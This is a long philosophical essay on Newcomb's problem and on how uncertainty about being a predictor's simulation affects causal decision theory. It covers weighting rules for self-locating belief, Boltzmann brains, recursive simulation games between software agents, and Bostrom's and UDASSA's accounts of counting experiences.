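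With N simulations per awakening, Dorothea's credence in being one of Theodora's simulations is 2N/(2N + 1), or 99.95% when N is 1,000. As N grows, the approximation improves and she becomes almost certain that she is not Dorothea, while each simulation's choice matters less. But the simulations need only match how Theodora responds to small changes in the policy Dorothea expects to follow. One simulation per awakening is enough for this, which lowers Dorothea's credence to 2/3, and she should cooperate in either case.

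### Weighting by responsiveness

Cooper and colleagues then drop the simulations. The resulting rule, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT), applies to any differentiable dependence function, meaning roughly one that has a definite slope everywhere.

Suppose you expect to follow policy *p* but shift a small fraction ε of the way towards always choosing some act *a*. GGT describes the dependant's response with two quantities, ρ and τ. After the shift, the probability that the dependant acts is approximately

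F(*p*) + ε × ρ × (τ(*a*) − F(*p*)).

Here τ(*a*) is the probability that the dependant acts if you are the dependant and you choose *a*. The weight ρ is the rate at which the dependant moves towards τ(*a*) as you move towards *a*. Your credence in being a given dependant is proportional to its ρ multiplied by the expected number of times it acts. Ordinary thirding is the special case in which every dependant is an exact copy with a weight of 1.

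The dependence function does not determine ρ and τ separately. Suppose you expect to take one box from the 75% predictor, so *p* = 1 and F(*p*) = 3/4. A small shift ε towards two-boxing lowers the probability that the box is full by ε/2, so

ρ × (3/4 − τ(both boxes)) = 1/2.

If ρ is 1, τ(both boxes) is 1/4. If ρ is 2/3, it is 0. A smaller ρ would make it negative, which a probability can't be, so GGT allows any weight of 2/3 or more here.

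The person has a weight of 1, so your credence in being the prediction is ρ/(1 + ρ). If you are the prediction, one-boxing raises the probability that the box is full by 1/(2ρ). Under CDT, the expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

(ρ/(1 + ρ)) × (1/(2ρ)) × $1,000,000 − (1/(1 + ρ)) × $1,000 = $499,000/(1 + ρ).

The $499,000 is the difference between the two policies' average payoffs, $750,000 and $251,000. One-boxing looks better whatever the weight, but the size of its advantage depends on the weight.

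| How you model the 75% predictor | Credence in being the prediction | Increase in the chance of a full box if you are the prediction and take one box | Expected gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin decides whether it simulates you, and you use thirding | 1/3 | 100 points | $332,667 |
| GGT with ρ = 2/3 | 2/5 | 75 points | $299,400 |
| GGT with ρ = 1 | 1/2 | 50 points | $249,500 |
| GGT with ρ = 99 | 99/100 | about 0.5 points | $4,990 |

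The coin story gives a lower credence than GGT allows, because in that story being the simulation would imply that the coin landed tails and that your choice settles the forecast. Under GGT, being the prediction gives you no new information about how reliable the predictor is. Setting ρ to 1 matches a predictor that always simulates you once and reverses the result a quarter of the time. Setting it to 99 matches one that also runs 98 more simulations and ignores their results.

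The paper's main theorem extends this result to every decision problem with differentiable dependence functions. A policy is ratifiable for a causal reasoner who uses GGT exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise its *ex ante* expected payoff. Every *ex ante* optimal policy meets this condition, whichever permitted weights you use. Some much worse policies may meet it too, as in the first version of the twins example.

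### When no credence will do

However, Cooper and colleagues prove that for some discontinuous dependence functions, no reasonable self-locating beliefs can make the best policy ratifiable. In their example, a perfect predictor poisoned a bottle of wine yesterday if there was any chance that you would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to you, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, so the best policy is never to drink.

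Suppose you expect to follow that policy. If you are the prediction, your choice makes no difference, because the person will leave the wine alone whether or not it is poisoned. If you are the person, the wine must be safe, because there was no chance you would drink it, and drinking it would gain you 1. You therefore have a causal reason to drink if you give any credence to being the person, so abstaining is not ratifiable.

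The proof assumes that your self-locating beliefs meet two conditions. First, you must give some credence to being any exact copy of you that has a chance of existing, and choosing an act must make it more likely that this copy performs it. Second, you must give no credence to being in situations that have no chance of arising, such as standing in front of poisoned wine when you are certain never to drink. Beliefs that broke either condition would be hard to defend.

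The difficulty arises because the predictor's response jumps suddenly. A predictor that ran ten simulations and poisoned the wine if any of them drank would have a continuous dependence function. The best policy would then be to drink about one time in 2,000, and a causal reasoner could be content with that. The simulations would usually miss such a small chance of drinking because they can only sample your choices. But a predictor that could read a software agent's source code might find the exact probability, and so could respond to any chance above zero.

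A similar problem arises if you and a simulation cannot randomise independently. Suppose you can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and the predictor has put $3 in whichever box its simulation of you did not take. If the simulation took neither, the predictor chose a box at random. If you and the simulation can toss separate coins, you can each pick a box at random, and you will gain 50 cents on average. If your coins always match, you will always pick the empty box, so you should keep your dollar. But if you expect to take neither box, you will think that each has an even chance of holding $3, so paying $1 for one looks like a good deal. The best policy is again not ratifiable.

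### Whether such a credence is about where you are

When a dependant is a real simulation, you have a reason for your credence that doesn't depend on which policy is best. You know how many simulations there are and cannot tell which participant you are. The credence also leads a causal reasoner to a good policy, which is a welcome result. With GGT, you instead derive a credence from the dependence function, and there need not be anyone else you could be.

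However, the credence is not simply wishful thinking, because Cooper and colleagues require that self-locating beliefs not depend on the payoffs. You cannot raise your credence in being the prediction just because the opaque box has become more valuable. In Adlam's betting cases, by contrast, the credences that suit the copies change with what they care about. And if an exact match in behaviour is enough to make the forecast a copy of you, as Cooper and colleagues suggest, a looser match might reasonably make it a partial copy.

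But behaviour does not settle the size of the credence. Halfers and thirders disagree about Sleeping Beauty, but both think there is one right answer. Under GGT, 2/5, 1/2 and 99/100 are all acceptable credences in being the same forecast, and nothing you could learn about how the forecast responds to you would favour one of them. The rule even lets you give a large weight to a coin tossed in the next room. The coin doesn't depend on what you do, so τ is the same for every act and any value of ρ fits. You could be 99% confident of being that coin without choosing any differently, though this would be an absurd belief about where you are.

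It is also unclear what being the forecast would involve. If you are a simulation, your choice is the simulation's choice. But if you are the 75% predictor's forecast and ρ is 1, then when you choose one box, the forecast is "one box" only three-quarters of the time. That makes sense if there is a simulation and someone sometimes misreports its choice, but without a simulation there is no one whose choice could be misreported.

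Two versions of the 75% predictor both run simulations. One tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate you, and the other always simulates you but reverses a quarter of the results. Their dependence functions are identical, but a thirder should have a credence of 1/3 in being the first predictor's simulation and 1/2 in being the second's, because the second runs simulations twice as often. These are ordinary beliefs about location, and you need to know the mechanism to form them, even though the dependence function is enough to work out which policy is best.

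The theorem is still useful to a causal reasoner who accepts this. Suppose you are sure that the forecast comes from simulations of you but don't know how many the predictor ran or how it combined the results. If you use thirding, you can know what to do without finding out, even if you are very unsure where you are, because every arrangement that produces the same dependence function favours the same policies.

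### Neal's statistical predictors

Neal would not take one box just because a predictor was 75% accurate. In his example, a predictor that sorts people into groups is right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. If you treat its forecast as a dependant, F(*p*) = 0.23 + 0.54*p*. With ρ set to 1, you should then be 50% confident that you are the forecast, and expect to gain $269,500 by taking one box. On Neal's view, taking one box would lose you $1,000.

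This disagreement comes from different views of what makes a policy good. Cooper and colleagues judge a policy by what it would lead you to expect, as EDT does. They note that a causal reasoner might judge policies differently even before the problem begins. If the predictor relies on your DNA at birth, committing to one box later in life cannot affect the forecast, so under CDT you should still plan to take both. GGT can reconcile a causal reasoner with the policy EDT recommends, but it gives someone who doubts that policy no reason to adopt it.

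A simpler case of Neal's shows how much GGT requires people to believe. In his impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor estimates what proportion of a population would take one box, then fills everyone's opaque box if the estimate is more than half and leaves them all empty otherwise. Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto, and you learn that either 80% or 20% of them would take one box. If you initially thought these equally likely and consider yourself typical, then taking one box should make you 80% confident that your opaque box is full. EDT therefore seems to favour taking one box.

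But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument therefore doesn't support taking one box here, and Neal concludes that you should take both. If you instead treated the forecast as a dependant, with F(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p* and ρ set to 1, you would be 50% confident that you were the forecast and would take one box for an expected gain of $299,500. Yet the forecast is only an estimate of how other people in Toronto choose.

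Medical cases raise the same difficulty. Suppose a lesion causes cancer and also inclines people to reason in ways that lead them to smoke. Your policy is then evidence about whether you have the lesion. Because a dependant can be any part of the world linked to your policy in this way, GGT could give you some credence in being the lesion, and so a supposedly causal reason not to smoke. One could avoid this by counting only predictions and other agents as dependants, or only processes that follow your reasoning, but then dependence alone would no longer determine where you could be.

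## Simulations that stop at or before the decision

How confident you should be that you are a simulation depends on what the predictor runs and when it stops. Once the predictor knows which boxes the simulated participant takes, it no longer needs the simulation and will probably switch it off. It could do so at three points.

| When the simulation stops | How far the simulated participant gets | Can their choice cause the forecast? |
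|---|---|---|
| Just after the choice | Takes the boxes and perhaps opens them | Yes |
| At the choice | Chooses, but never sees what follows | Yes |
| Before the choice | Thinks about the problem for a while | No, because they never choose |

A comment under *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* describes the first case. The simulated participant chooses, finds that the boxes are "full of static or something", and then ceases to exist.

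The second case is harder to arrange, because people can change their minds. Suppose the predictor stops the simulation when the participant has decided but has not yet touched a box. A participant who knows this and is still there a second after deciding can infer that they are not the simulation, and can then reach for the second box. The predictor therefore has to run the simulation until the choice is final, because stopping any earlier means stopping before the choice.

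In the first two cases, the simulation's choice causes the forecast. The argument for one-boxing therefore works as before, as long as you could be something that exists for only a few minutes and has memories of a life it didn't live.

### A life of a few minutes

The short life is not much of an obstacle. O'Leary's waking in the boot of his car at 1:00 is brief and he soon forgets it, but when he wakes he still has to ask whether it is 1:00 or 2:00. Nor does it matter that the person lives for decades and the simulation for minutes. You know that you are now choosing between the boxes, and the person and the simulation each do this once. (A later section considers weighting copies by how long they last.)

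The borrowed memories raise a more serious doubt, which physicists and philosophers have discussed in connection with Boltzmann brains. A Boltzmann brain is a conscious brain that forms by chance from randomly moving matter, with false memories, and soon falls apart. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, explains why cosmologists take the idea seriously. If the energy of empty space stays constant, the universe will expand forever but never cool to absolute zero. Given enough time, random fluctuations might then produce far more brains in your present state than evolution will. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that these fluctuations would not occur in empty space, but this is still disputed.

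If most brains in your state are Boltzmann brains, it seems that you are probably one. Carroll objects that this conclusion undermines itself. You reached it using physics you remember learning, but a Boltzmann brain's memories of physics are accidents, so if you are one, you have no reason to trust the argument. Following the philosopher David Albert, Carroll calls such a belief "cognitively unstable". He recommends giving almost no credence to any cosmology in which Boltzmann brains predominate, even before looking at the evidence.

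The possibility that you are the predictor's simulation can't be dismissed in the same way, because it leaves your evidence for it intact. You believe that the predictor runs simulations because you remember it telling you so. If you are the simulation, nobody ever told you anything, but your memories come from a scan of someone who was told. Carroll points out that a photograph of a birthday party is normally good evidence that there was a party, but not if the photograph formed by chance. The simulation's memories are like a copy of a genuine photograph. As with Dr. Evil's memories, you would be wrong only about whom the remembered events happened to.

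The predictor could have invented the person as well. Neal mentions the possibility that there is no real participant and no money, and admits that it would be a major consideration in practice, but sets it aside. Carroll's worry has some force here, because a predictor that made up your past could also have made up its account of how it works. But if there is no real participant, neither choice gains or loses anyone anything. The possibility therefore makes the choice less important without favouring either option, provided it does not change the relative probabilities of being a real person and being a simulation of one.

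A belief also probably shouldn't be dismissed just because it seems to undermine itself. In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) imagines that you swallow a pill from a bottle you believe contains aspirin, then read on the label that the pills are "Labelscramble", a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you believe the label, it seems you should stop trusting it. But suppose you were already certain the bottle was correctly labelled and that only Labelscramble could make you misread it. You should then conclude that you took Labelscramble, because otherwise you would not have seen those words. Your eyesight is unreliable, but what you saw is still evidence and happens to be correct. Elga argues that a similar analysis removes the apparent instability from the Boltzmann brain case.

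*Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain* (Dogramaci and Schoenfield 2024) gives a different reason for thinking that you are not a Boltzmann brain. A Boltzmann brain could have any experience, and most possible experiences are a meaningless jumble, whereas an ordinary observer's experiences have to fit together well enough to represent a real environment. Your orderly experience is therefore less likely if you are a Boltzmann brain than if you are an ordinary observer. If you were confident of being an ordinary observer before you considered the cosmological evidence, you should remain confident.

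This argument gives you no reason to think you aren't a predictor's simulation, because the simulation's experience is as orderly as the person's. The same method can even raise the probability that you are the simulation. Suppose predictors scan one person in a billion and simulate each of them once. Before you consider your current experience, these numbers make the odds a billion to one that you are a person. But every simulation faces two boxes after a scan, and only one person in a billion does. That experience is therefore a billion times as likely for a simulation, which makes the odds even. Dogramaci and Schoenfield deny that you must set your starting odds by counting observers, so they could start with lower odds that you are a simulation. Those odds would have to be about a thousand times lower for your final credence to fall below the 1/1001 that one-boxing requires.

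Elga mentions the view that consciousness requires an appropriate evolutionary past, which would mean that Boltzmann brains are not conscious. The view applies less clearly to the simulation, because a scanner copied its organisation from a brain that did evolve. Anyone who accepts the view would have to say whether being copied from an evolved brain is enough.

### What a simulation has to lose

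A simulation that is about to end will never spend any money, so its reason for taking one box must be concern for the real person. Neal agrees with Carlsmith that without this concern you should decide as if you were the real person, so CDT recommends taking both boxes, while EDT still recommends taking one.

But Neal thinks that such indifference would be bizarre, since the simulation's thoughts are almost the same as the person's and the simulation can never be sure that it is not the person. In a footnote, he also doubts that the attitude is coherent, because it requires a special concern for "me" that is separate from concern for people who closely resemble me. Who I am changes from minute to minute, so this concern would not extend to my future self. Since decisions affect only the future, an egoist who does not care about their future self has no reason to decide anything.

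An egoist can answer that Neal has misdescribed what egoists care about. They care about their future self because it will develop from their present self and inherit their current thoughts and intentions, not because it will resemble them. The real person is not the simulation's future self in this sense. Both developed from the person who entered the scanner, but the real person will inherit nothing the simulation has thought since then. On this account, the simulation has no future self, so an egoist in its position has nothing to gain from either choice. This view seems coherent, even if it is unattractive, and it leads a causal reasoner to take both boxes.

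A similar dispute arose over *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a forum post about identical copies who each want money only for themselves. One commenter argued that physically identical agents cannot have different goals. Others replied that the copies have the same goal, "I get the money", but that a different event satisfies it for each copy. The second view is more plausible, since two strangers can both want to win the same race.

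The first commenter's remedy was for someone called D, who wants to be king of the universe, to replace the desire that "I" be king with the desire that D be king before entering a copying machine. The copy will then want D to be king too. Another commenter asked what happens if you step out of the machine and find that you are the copy. You would have given up your own chance of the throne. The simulation in Newcomb's problem gives up no such chance, because it could never have received the money. An egoist who can change their desires therefore has a purely selfish reason to start caring about the person who will leave the building. They must do so before the scan, so that the simulation inherits this concern and takes one box, and the person collects $1,000,000.

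An egoist might also try to postpone the choice in order to go on existing, if the predictor will switch them off as soon as they choose. This does not favour either box, but it means the predictor may need to set a time limit.

On one unusual view, a simulated person's experience continues after the simulation is switched off. Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, proposes that you are an abstract pattern of experiences and memories with no particular location, and that what happens to you next is whatever an ideal method of induction would predict from that pattern. In his example, you simulate a world containing a woman called Charlie and then shut it down. Charlie disappears from your screen, but Müller holds that she will go on experiencing her world essentially as before, because induction from her experience so far predicts this.

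This would give a selfish simulation a future to care about, but it would not make the simulation argument for one-boxing work. Müller denies that "I am in a simulation" is a meaningful factual claim, so a causal reasoner would have no credence in it to use. McQueen and Müller (2026) debate the view in *Realism about the external world* and make clear that anyone who accepts it has to give up the idea that we all inhabit a physical world that exists at the fundamental level.

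### Stopping before the choice

A predictor might not need to simulate the whole deliberation. It could stop once it had seen which way the participant was leaning and extrapolate the rest. Let S be the probability that the simulation is still running at the moment when you choose. The arithmetic is the same as for someone who doubts that the predictor ran a simulation at all. Thirding gives you a credence of S/(1 + S) in being the simulation, and the expected gain from one-boxing under CDT is

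(S × $1,000,000 − $1,000) / (1 + S).

As before, a causal reasoner should take one box only if S is above 0.001 on thirding, or above about 0.002 on halfing, but here S can fall while you deliberate.

The following example does not come from the literature. You must make your choice when a bell rings. In each minute of simulated deliberation, there is a 50% chance that the predictor decides it has seen enough, stops the simulation and extrapolates. You know this, but you do not know whether or when it stopped its simulation of you.

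| The bell rings after | S | Credence in being the simulation (thirding) | Expected gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 33% | $332,667 |
| 5 minutes | 3.1% | 3.0% | $29,333 |
| 9 minutes | 0.195% | 0.195% | $951 |
| 10 minutes | 0.098% | 0.098% | −$23 |

A thirder should take one box if the bell rings after nine minutes and both boxes if it rings after ten, while a halfer should already take both at nine. If the predictor extrapolates correctly, the extra minute of thinking reduces the thirder's payout from $1,000,000 to $1,000.

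Now suppose the predictor always stops the simulation after eight minutes, the bell rings after ten, and there is a clock on the wall. When the clock passes eight minutes, you know you are the person. S is zero, so as a causal reasoner you take both boxes. The simulation never reached the thought "I am still here, so I must be real", but a competent predictor can foresee that you will think it, and so leaves the opaque box empty. If the predictor foresaw this by working through the last two minutes of your thoughts step by step, the simulation would not really have stopped, and you could still be in it.

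During the first eight minutes, you are as likely to be the simulation as the person, and you want the predictor to expect you to take one box. If you could make an irrevocable resolution to take one box, as the people Yudkowsky imagines can, you would have a causal reason to make it, with the usual expected gain of $499,500. An ordinary resolution is not enough, because you know that after eight minutes you will have no reason to keep it.

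The philosopher Gregory Kavka described the same difficulty in 1983, in a thought experiment called the toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the billionaire will pay you in the morning. You keep the money even if you never drink the toxin. You may not use tricks such as hypnosis or a side bet that would penalise you for not drinking.

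You get the money for intending to drink, whether or not you then do. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill for a day. If you know at midnight that you will have no reason to drink, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. Kavka concluded that you cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit you. The philosopher David Gauthier later argued that you can rationally form the intention and then drink, because you do better by following the whole plan than by having no plan. Someone who agrees with Gauthier could resolve during the first eight minutes to take one box and keep to that afterwards, but they would no longer be choosing each act by its effects.

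The billionaire pays for the intention itself, whereas the predictor fills the box according to what it expects you to do. Suppose you somehow form the intention and then abandon it. A crude predictor that assumes people do what they intend at eight minutes will fill the box, and you can leave with $1,001,000. A better one will foresee that you will change your mind and leave the box empty, even if your intention was sincere.

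### Simulations within simulations

A simulated situation may include another simulation, which may include another, and the series has to end somewhere. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a device that lets two software agents watch a simulation of their own interaction before they act. Suppose the agents play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier for Dorothea and Theodora: 3 each if both cooperate, 2 each if both defect, and 5 for an agent who defects against one who cooperates. Only the real agents' actions determine the payoffs, and the simulated agents care only about what really happens.

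A device that runs only one simulation does not help. The simulated agents have no simulation to watch, so any agents who see one know they are real. Their choices can no longer influence each other, and both defect.

In the recursive version, the simulated agents can use the device too, as can the agents in the simulation they watch, and so on. To prevent an endless series, the device has a fixed chance, say 1%, of failing to run each time. The agents at the level where it fails act first, without having watched a simulation. The pair above watches them and then acts, and this repeats at each level up until the real pair has seen every simulation and chooses.

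Agents who have watched three simulations know that there are three levels below them, but not whether anyone is watching them. The chance that they are real is 1%, however many simulations they have seen. Suppose both agents follow the rule of cooperating unless they have seen a defection. An agent who defects gains 2 if it is real. If it is simulated, the real agents will see the defection and both defect, so it loses 1. The expected gain from defecting is

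0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.97,

so the agents cooperate. With these payoffs, the rule works as long as the device runs each simulation with a probability of at least 2/3.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to one that the agents repeat indefinitely, meaning that any strategy has the same expected payoff in both. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. In the recursive game, only the last round counts, but nobody knows which round that is. If *p* is the probability that the device runs each simulation, the probability that round *k* is the last is

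*p*^(*k* − 1) × (1 − *p*).

This is also the weight of round *k* in a repeated game where each round counts *p* times as much as the one before. The two games therefore have the same equilibria, including some bad ones. Both agents can still defect at every level, or one agent can threaten the other into accepting a bad outcome whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

The agents do not need a controversial decision theory to cooperate, because other agents may be watching and will react to what they do. Their uncertainty about where they are is also unusually easy to handle. In a single run of the device, no two pairs have seen the same number of simulations, so no pair has an exact duplicate elsewhere. Each pair still cannot tell whether it is real, because it does not know how many levels are above it. Thirders and most halfers agree on how to answer that question, since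 it is like asking whether a game of unknown length has reached its last round.

The scheme requires that agents cannot tell a simulation from reality in any other way. Kovarik and colleagues think this can be achieved in simple settings. In their example, Alice and Bob each give a trusted third party, Cecile, a program that decides how much to donate to a charity after seeing what the simulated programs gave. The programs receive only a list of numbers, so they cannot tell which run is real. If they instead had to donate from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

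The scheme also depends on the agents not knowing when the series will end. Suppose the device always runs exactly 99 simulations. Agents who have seen 99 know that they are real, so they defect whatever those simulations showed. Agents one level below know that their choice therefore can't affect the real outcome, so they have no reason to cooperate either. The same reasoning applies at each level down to the innermost simulation, just as it does in a prisoner's dilemma that two players know they will repeat exactly 100 times.

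## Partial, unreliable and redundant copies

So far we have counted each simulation of you as one place where you could be. Some simulations are harder to count. If a computer does its work three times to catch mistakes, you might be in three places or just one. If its parts are so unreliable that it finishes your deliberation only by luck, the process might be only partly a copy of you. How a causal reasoner counts these cases can change which boxes they take.

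### One experience or two

If two brains are in exactly the same conscious state, there may be two experiences that are exactly alike, or only one experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls the first view "Duplication" and the second "Unification". Tappenden's Hydra, one mind with many bodies, is an example of Unification. Bostrom treats the number of people as a separate question, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once.

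His case for Duplication rests mainly on what would follow if Unification were true. Copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so the suffering would be no reason not to do it. The universe also appears to be infinite, and in an infinite universe chance processes will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Every possible pain would then exist whatever we did, so if Unification were true, nobody could cause or prevent any pain.

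Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will mistakenly measure 3.1, but far more will measure 2.7, so your own reading is good evidence. On Unification, observers who share an experience count only once. Experiences of reading 3.1 would be about as common as experiences of reading 2.7, so your reading would be very little evidence of the true temperature.

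Bruno, a contributor to an online mailing list, called the ethical argument "wishful thinking". An unwelcome consequence does not make a view false. But Bostrom thinks the dispute gets part of its meaning from its implications for ethics and evidence, which makes those implications relevant. Bruno proposes that every experience occurs but some histories are much rarer than others, which still requires a way to weigh experiences that are all certain to exist.

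Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap small parts between them until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of these brains, you never seem to move, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two experiences throughout, one at each end of the table, whichever brain we say has moved.

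If Duplication is true, a faithful simulation adds an experience that could be the one you are having. If Unification is true, you and the simulation share one experience as long as your states match, and running the simulation a hundred more times adds no further experiences.

### Splitting a computer down the middle

On Duplication, there must be some stage at which one experience becomes two. Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines dividing one lengthwise:

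1. Current flows along the computer's copper wires as it runs the program.
2. We imagine a plane down the middle of each wire.
3. We insert a thin sheet of insulation along that plane.
4. We move the two halves far apart and adjust the power supply so that each works as the original did.

We divide the memory and logic gates in the same way. There is one experience at the start and two at the end. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and step 4 only separates two computers that already work independently. The second experience must therefore begin at step 3, even though no current was crossing the middle of the wires. Before step 3, if something had blocked the top half of a wire, current would have flowed around it through the bottom half. After step 3, each half would keep running by itself if it received different inputs. What would have happened in other circumstances matters here, as it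 does in Chalmers's account of implementation.

We could also insulate one component at a time. Each logic gate then becomes two gates side by side, whose outputs join before they reach the next pair. A single gate is too simple to produce experience, so there is still only one experience. But as the separate stretches get larger and stay separate for longer, one will eventually be enough to produce some experience by itself. There might then be two experiences of the green walls but only one of deciding which boxes to take.

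In a footnote, Neal asks whether a computer that performs every operation twice to correct errors would produce two conscious beings. On Bostrom's account it would produce one, as long as it combines the results after each operation. Some people count an artificial intelligence and its exact duplicate as one being, and Neal asks them whether a barely perceptible difference in colour would make them two. Unification implies that they would become two as soon as their experiences differed. Neal ends by asking whether the answer matters.

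### Processors that vote

Redundancy can matter a great deal to a causal reasoner. Suppose the predictor's computer runs your simulation on three processors and uses the majority result as the prediction.

If the processors compare results after every operation, any processor that makes an error is immediately corrected to match the other two. On Bostrom's account, there is one simulated experience, and its choice determines the prediction. Your credence in being the simulation is 1/2, and under CDT one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing, as usual.

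Now suppose the processors compare only their final choices. Their computations could have differed before that point, so there are three simulated experiences, and your credence that you are the person is 1/4. If you are certain that the others will take one box, your vote cannot change the majority. Taking both boxes then gains you $1,000 if you are the person and costs nothing if you are a simulation, so it is worth $250 more on average. Always taking one box is therefore not ratifiable. If each processor generates its own random numbers, this is Neal's case of three simulations, and a causal reasoner can settle on taking one box with probability 0.99983.

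However, processors that check one another would normally receive the same inputs, including the same random numbers. The other two then always agree, so your vote never matters. Two-boxing is worth $250 more whatever they choose, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty.

| When the processors compare results | Simulated experiences | What CDT recommends | What the person receives |
|---|---|---|---|
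| After every operation | 1 | One box | $1,000,000 |
| At the end, with separate random numbers | 3 | One box with probability 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 on average |
| At the end, with the same random numbers | 3 | Both boxes | $1,000 |

Hardware errors could occasionally split the other two votes. But errors would have to change a processor's choice about once in 6,000 runs before one-boxing became the better act.

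It is hard to believe that a causal reasoner should give up almost a million dollars because of when three processors compare their results. Accepting Unification would avoid this result, but a less drastic solution is to say that there are three experiences and only one choice, which happens on all three processors. This is possible because Bostrom allows that one person may have several experiences. Someone who holds the multiple-location view will therefore take one box in every row of the table except the second, where the processors can draw different random numbers. Standard CDT cannot use this solution, because it holds the other processors' choices fixed.

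### Components that work by luck

Bostrom imagines another way to divide the computer gradually, using insulation that lets signals through with some probability, which we can lower from one to zero. If signals usually get through but by chance none do during a particular run, the two halves behave as if they were separate. It is unclear whether there is then one experience or two.

The same difficulty arises for a single computer with unreliable parts. Suppose a logic gate should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, but each gate follows its rule only 99% of the time. A computer made of such gates will usually go wrong, but with enough luck it could go through exactly the steps that a reliable computer would. Whether it has then run the program may depend on why the gates are unreliable:

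- The gates may be reliable in themselves, with a device attached to each that sometimes disables it. If no device switches on during the run, the computer has run the program.
- Some of the devices may switch on and produce random outputs that happen to be correct. The computer has then only mimicked the program.
- The gates may have no reliable core, so that responding correctly with a certain probability is simply how they work.

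Bostrom thinks we have to accept degrees of experience because of the last kind of computer. We can imagine a series of computers with less and less reliable gates, all of which happen to go through the right steps. The first certainly runs the program, and the last, whose gates ignore their inputs, certainly does not. It is implausible that all the experience disappears at one exact level of reliability. Nor can it disappear part by part, because the gates are equally unreliable everywhere, so no part should go first. Bostrom concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly while its character stays the same. A computer might produce 0.85 of a mind. If that mind is in pain, the pain feels no different, but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

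Bostrom's account weakens Chalmers's argument that your experience would not fade if surgeons replaced your neurons with chips. Chalmers thinks fading would have to turn bright reds into something like pale pinks, and that you would surely notice. On Bostrom's account, though, the amount of experience could fall to zero without any change for you to notice. This removes one reason to think that chips have experience, but it does not show that they lack it.

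The argument for fractions is not conclusive. If you remove grains from a heap of sand one by one, there is no exact point at which it stops being a heap. We usually say that it is indeterminate whether a heap is still there, not that there are 0.85 heaps. Bostrom grants that one could say the same about experience, and suggests that fractions would then make our ordinary idea of a mind more precise. They would be a useful convention, and we would need a reason to choose one scale over another.

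The scale matters when you use it to set your credence. Let *f* be the amount of experience in the simulation relative to the person's. If you divide your credence in proportion to experience, your credence that you are the simulation should be *f*/(1 + *f*), the same as a thirder's would be if *f* were the probability that the simulation was still running. With *f* at 0.85, one-boxing is worth about $459,000 more than two-boxing under CDT, and it is better whenever *f* is above 0.001. But suppose a lucky run contains 1,000 operations, each with a 99% chance of going right. If *f* is the reliability of each operation, it is 0.99 and you should take one box, but if *f* is the probability that the whole run goes right, it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and you should take both. Bostrom's argument implies that the amount of experience depends on the reliability of the components, but it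 doesn't imply a particular formula.

### Weighing places by how hard they are to find

A rival measure, UDASSA, gives a place more weight the less information it takes to find you there. The name combines "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, the computer engineer Wei Dai first proposed it on a mailing list, and the researcher Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011.

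The universal distribution gives every pattern of information a weight, which is the probability that an abstract computer that can run any program would output the pattern if fed random bits. Short programs turn up by chance more often than long ones, so if the shortest program that outputs a pattern is *K* bits long, the pattern's weight is roughly (1/2)^*K*.

Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* applies this to observer-moments, which are stretches of consciousness too short to contain any noticeable change. You should expect your present moment to have a relatively high weight. Finney suspects that most of the weight of a moment like yours comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a world and one that finds you in it. The person and the simulation are in the same world, so only the second part can differ between them. If the simulation takes *d* more bits to find than the person,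 your credence in being the simulation is

1 / (1 + 2^*d*).

An extra bit therefore has the same effect as an extra minute before the bell in the earlier example. A causal reasoner should take one box at nine bits but both boxes at ten.

Supporters of UDASSA apply it to a computer two atoms thick that someone splits into two computers, each one atom thick. If programs locate your experience by its physical coordinates, two equally short programs locate it in the thick computer, one for each layer. The thick computer therefore has the same weight as two thin ones, so splitting it doesn't change the total weight, and nobody has to say exactly when one mind became two. Running the same simulation twice also roughly doubles the weight, because exact copies count separately.

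| What the predictor uses | Unification | Bostrom's account of Duplication | UDASSA with physical coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thin computer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A computer twice as thick | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The thick computer after splitting | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A thin computer that runs the program twice | 1 | 2 | about 2 |

If your credence in being the simulation is 1/2 when it runs on the thin computer, doubling the computer's thickness raises your credence to 2/3, although you could not notice the difference. If experiences also matter in proportion to their weight, then moving a simulated person to a computer half as thick would be as bad as tossing a coin to decide whether to switch them off, which is very hard to accept.

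UDASSA treats time similarly. A person's decades of life don't make it more likely that you are now the person rather than the simulation, because hardly any of those moments are like this one. But the speed of the simulation could matter. If the predictor's computer runs your thoughts 1,000 times faster than your brain does, each simulated moment lasts a thousandth as long, and a thousandth as many time coordinates lead to it. Your credence in being the simulation is then 1/1001, which with the usual prizes leaves a causal reasoner indifferent between taking one box and taking both. If the computer were any faster, they should take both.

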